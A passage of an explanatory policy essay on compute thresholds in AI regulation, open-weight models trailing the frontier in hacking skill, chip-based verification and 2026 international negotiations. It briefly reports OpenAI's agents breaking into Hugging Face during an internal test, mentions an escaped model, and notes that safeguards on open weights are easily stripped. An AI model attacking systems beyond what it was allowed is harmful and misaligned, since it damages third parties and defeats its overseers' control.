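A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only part of its network. If such a model activates 49 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³), or about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. If the whole network contains a trillion parameters, using that number instead would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and put the model above both thresholds, but most of those operations would never have taken place. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticizes policymakers for not specifying how to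 treat such models, and recommends counting every expert because they all contribute to performance.

The EU's threshold allows for exceptions in both directions. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as high-impact based on other indicators, such as benchmark results, according to the law firm Fenwick's article *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. California's law has no such exceptions for individual models.

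California and Illinois also set a revenue threshold, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that crossed the computation threshold but had $300 million in revenue would have to publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but would not need a safety framework. According to Mondaq, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the company is based. Collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American assets would be harder.

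### Arguments over the threshold

Regulators need to know which models to scrutinize before anyone can test them. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training computation is the most suitable measure available. A cloud company that rents out chips can verify it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so a threshold can exempt small firms. At the favourable rental price they assume, the main training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. A developer can't easily avoid the rules by using less computation, because with the same methods this would generally produce a weaker model.

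Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. None of these relationships is exact, so Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards it needed.

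Under this arrangement, if a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. The arrangement does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, since they escape the tests that would have revealed the danger.

Hooker objects mainly that compute thresholds miss capable models trained with less compute. Over about two years, the best score by a small model on a public leaderboard rose from roughly 39% to 77%. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to better data and training methods, which the thresholds ignore, and notes that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. She led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer that turned her essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company has an interest in how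 AI is regulated, but the leaderboard scores don't depend on that interest.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one adjusted each year to the models released, and would combine computation with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would stay up to date, but one that always selected the top 5% of models, for instance, would select the same share whether all or none of that year's models were dangerous.

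Both sides accept that computation is an imperfect guide to risk. They disagree mainly about how quickly it will become less reliable. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual, which would give governments time to adjust the threshold.

### How the measure has held up

A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train but beat many frontier models at programming.

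Heim and Koessler advised counting only the computation used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later stages usually added only about 1%. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages' share at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. The EU and California count the later stages too, which makes the total more complete. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model's abilities far more than one spent on pre-training.

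Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar problem. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could keep capable models below the legal thresholds.

A training threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that customers could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by letting it compute for longer. But without further research, a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Counting this computation toward the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

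Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates their training computation and combines their benchmark results into a capability index.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Capability index | Above the EU line? | Above the states' line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
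| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, used just over a quarter of GPT-4's computation but scores 22 points higher on the index. It roughly matches Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5. A model can therefore fall below both thresholds while performing much like models above them. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the index measures general ability, so these figures don't show that Kimi K2.5 is dangerous.

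Lowering the threshold would help only to a limited extent. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as multiplying training computation by 5 to 20. A cautious state could therefore divide 10²⁶ by 20, giving a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴. This would narrowly cover Kimi K2.5 but still miss DeepSeek-V3.2.

A lower threshold also covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. A regulator with a few dozen technical staff could check that many notifications but not examine every model closely.

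### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on the company rather than the model. In their sample wording, the rules would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one.

A spending test avoids several awkward questions about how to count computation, such as whether a developer should count a failed training run that it had to restart, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect them to have trouble keeping the answers current. States might also answer them differently.

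Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks aren't properties of any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or ignore an employee who intends to sabotage its security. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. The company might also use an unreleased model in a risky way. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become unsafe overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the business. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

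A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and the practice would be easy to notice because there are so few leading developers. A spending test would also cover a start-up that had raised billions but not yet sold anything, whereas a revenue test would not.

The approach works less well if dangerous abilities become cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would cost about $4 million at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Salaries, experiments and failed runs would add a great deal, but a company could probably produce such a model while spending far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would miss dangerous models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer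 to this.

Rules aimed at large companies still make sense, because those companies usually reach new abilities first and can afford to comply. California and Illinois already use computation to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones among them. But a company's spending and revenue are poor predictors of when a smaller competitor will catch up.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

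In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

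Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that the overall gap is almost twice what public benchmarks suggest. Interconnects, a newsletter, notes that the usual comparisons test models in simple set-ups rather than with the software tools their developers train them to use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

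AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump that closed models such as Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Four months is therefore a rough average for recent models, and open-weight developers might take less time or much longer to reproduce the next dangerous ability.

A requirement that models must not enter computer systems without authorisation protects network owners only from the models that meet it. A leading developer might put a proven permission layer between its model and the internet, have an auditor check it, and monitor every customer. A few months later, someone could download an open-weight model with similar skills and run it on a private server with no permission layer or monitoring. The evidence about the first model would still be sound, but attackers could use the second to break into a vulnerable network.

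Open-weight developers can train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove that training. AISI reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was weaker at that task.

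Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study its internals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models.

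### What a few months can buy

A rule that binds only the leading developers can still give defenders time before other developers catch up. AISI describes this period as time to prepare. During it, the companies that run the most capable models can cut off malicious users, and security teams can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

The value of that time depends on how quickly people fix flaws. Suppose a new model reveals 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's owners fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. After four months 250 are left, and after seven about 90, so in the extra three months owners remove about 160 targets, nearly two-thirds of those left. If it took them a year to fix half, about 790 flaws would remain after four months and 670 after seven, a drop of only about 15%.

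Publishing a repair can help an attacker, because it shows where the weakness was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to distribute repairs quickly as well as write them.

A rule that delays the leading developers may also shorten their lead over open-weight competitors. If a review holds back a leading model for a month while an open-weight competitor continues on its own schedule, a four-month lead shrinks to three. If the competitor learns mainly by distilling the leader's released models, the delay will slow it down too, and most of the lead will remain. The developer can use the delay to give trusted defenders early access, so they can start repairs before the public release.

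Some harms can't be repaired in a comparable way. Even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from a published viral genome to authorisation, so four months' warning would do little against a new engineered disease. People also can't install an update that protects them from a convincing fake call from a relative. In these cases, the warning helps mainly if governments use the time to restrict dangerous materials, alert the public or persuade open-weight developers to hold back a particular ability.

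The gap also doesn't protect anyone from the leading model itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so Hugging Face had no waiting period in which to prepare. Rules on the leading developer matter immediately for a model like that, while protection from a similar open model ends when somebody publishes the weights.

### Checking compliance across borders

Slowing the followers as well would require rules that bind developers in other countries, and each government would want evidence that the others were complying. Many proposals start with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four features that make computing power suitable for regulation: governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and a few companies control its supply.

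| Method | What it could detect | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that their recorded owner cannot account for | Sales records and export licences | An international register that follows each chip |
| Location check | A chip that has moved out of a permitted area | Early location software | A general legal duty to use it |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips, or activity that does not fit the records | Satellite images, electricity data and some export-control visits | Routine inspection under an AI treaty |
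| Shavit's scheme | A large training run that breaks agreed rules | Research on some of the parts | The complete system |

A chip register would work like a car register, with manufacturers recording each advanced chip's first owner and later owners reporting sales, losses and disposals. An inspector who found 80,000 chips at a company registered as owning 100,000 would know that 20,000 were missing. The register would be most reliable for new chips, because many older ones have already been sold and may be hard to trace if buyers used intermediaries. It would not show how anyone used a chip.

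A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be congested. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that could indicate which country its chips were in. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that year, would require some form of location verification for exported advanced chips.

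Inspectors could also visit data centres. Large ones are hard to hide because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. An inspector could count the chips inside and calculate the most training that could have taken place. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip, can carry out about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A site with 10,000 of them could perform at most 9.9 × 10²⁵ in a year, just under the threshold in the three states. Newer chips are several times faster, so any limit on their number would have to be lower. Inspectors would need records from inside the site to learn whether the chips were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

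Cloud companies could provide some of those records by checking who rents their chips. But Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that proposals for identity checks have themselves used compute thresholds to decide which customers to check. Hooker adds that tracing training spread across many owners' machines may be infeasible.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more complete scheme in 2023. Low-level software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector could later retrieve. The developer would keep records of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat selected parts of the training to confirm that the recorded process produced the weights in the snapshots. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody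 could secretly build up a large stock.

Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a company used 1% of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run, by the same arithmetic as for the factory's fuses. This assumes that the inspectors can sample from all the company's chips and that nobody has altered the saved snapshots.

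Parts of Shavit's scheme exist. Some current chips can prove which low-level software they are running, and researchers have developed methods for checking training records. But no country uses the full system, and engineers would still have to make it secure against a government determined to cheat. Shavit also designed the scheme to keep models and data confidential, which matters because a rival government would learn a lot from another country's training records.

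All of these methods are best at finding large training runs, so the problems with compute thresholds affect them too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training. A group that fine-tuned an open-weight model for cyberattacks might need too few chips for inspectors to notice. Chip checks could support an agreement not to train models above a certain size, but they could not show that existing models were behaving safely.

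### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and research sites to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, put seals on containers, install cameras and take dust samples. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and for the most readily usable material it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. Compute verification would also need a quantity and a deadline, because finding an illegal training run a year later would be of little use if the developer had already published the weights.

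Nuclear material and advanced chips are both hard to produce, and a small number of facilities control an important part of the supply of each. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can weigh nuclear material spread through the pipes of a reprocessing plant.

But chips, unlike nuclear material, leave no radioactive trace, and the same chip can train a dangerous model one week and recommend films the next. Weapons-grade uranium in an unexpected place is suspicious because it has few peaceful uses, whereas a thousand AI chips may only mean that somebody has opened a data centre. The finished products differ even more, because each new bomb requires more nuclear material, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and run them on far fewer chips than the training required.

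Nuclear inspection has also failed. Iraq concealed much of its weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, because inspectors had concentrated on the sites it declared. In response, governments agreed to give inspectors wider access. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can warn other governments but can't force a country to comply, and a warning about AI might leave much less time to respond.

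The United States and China would also both have to accept full inspection for an AI treaty to reach most of the leading developers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require this of them or of the other three states it recognises as nuclear powers. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their medium-range missiles is a more encouraging precedent, since it let each side inspect the other's sites. But missiles are much easier to recognise than a forbidden training run.

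### Negotiations in late 2026

Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and planned another exchange by November. Washington also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which could stop one government from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack by the other. The channel doesn't require either side to limit its models or admit inspectors.

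Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body in a September interview, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations that its members have no legal duty to follow. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described a more ambitious body that would evaluate AI models before release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). To evaluate them, it would need access that so far only developers and their home governments can provide.

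On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They urged members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

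By 3 December Solomon was calling a global safety board urgent, but he would not confirm that it would be set up (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). According to Uuk, the open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully had also asked them to support the board. The letter included claims about the computation developers use among those the EU should be able to verify.

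The EU renewed its push for a global agreement in November, hoping Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make one easier to reach. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, saw an opportunity to work with the new Congress but expected progress to take time.

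If the United States and China did not join, a new board would have little power over the companies that make most of the leading closed and open models. It could still test open-weight models as soon as they were released, because anyone can download them, and tell its members which weaknesses to fix first.
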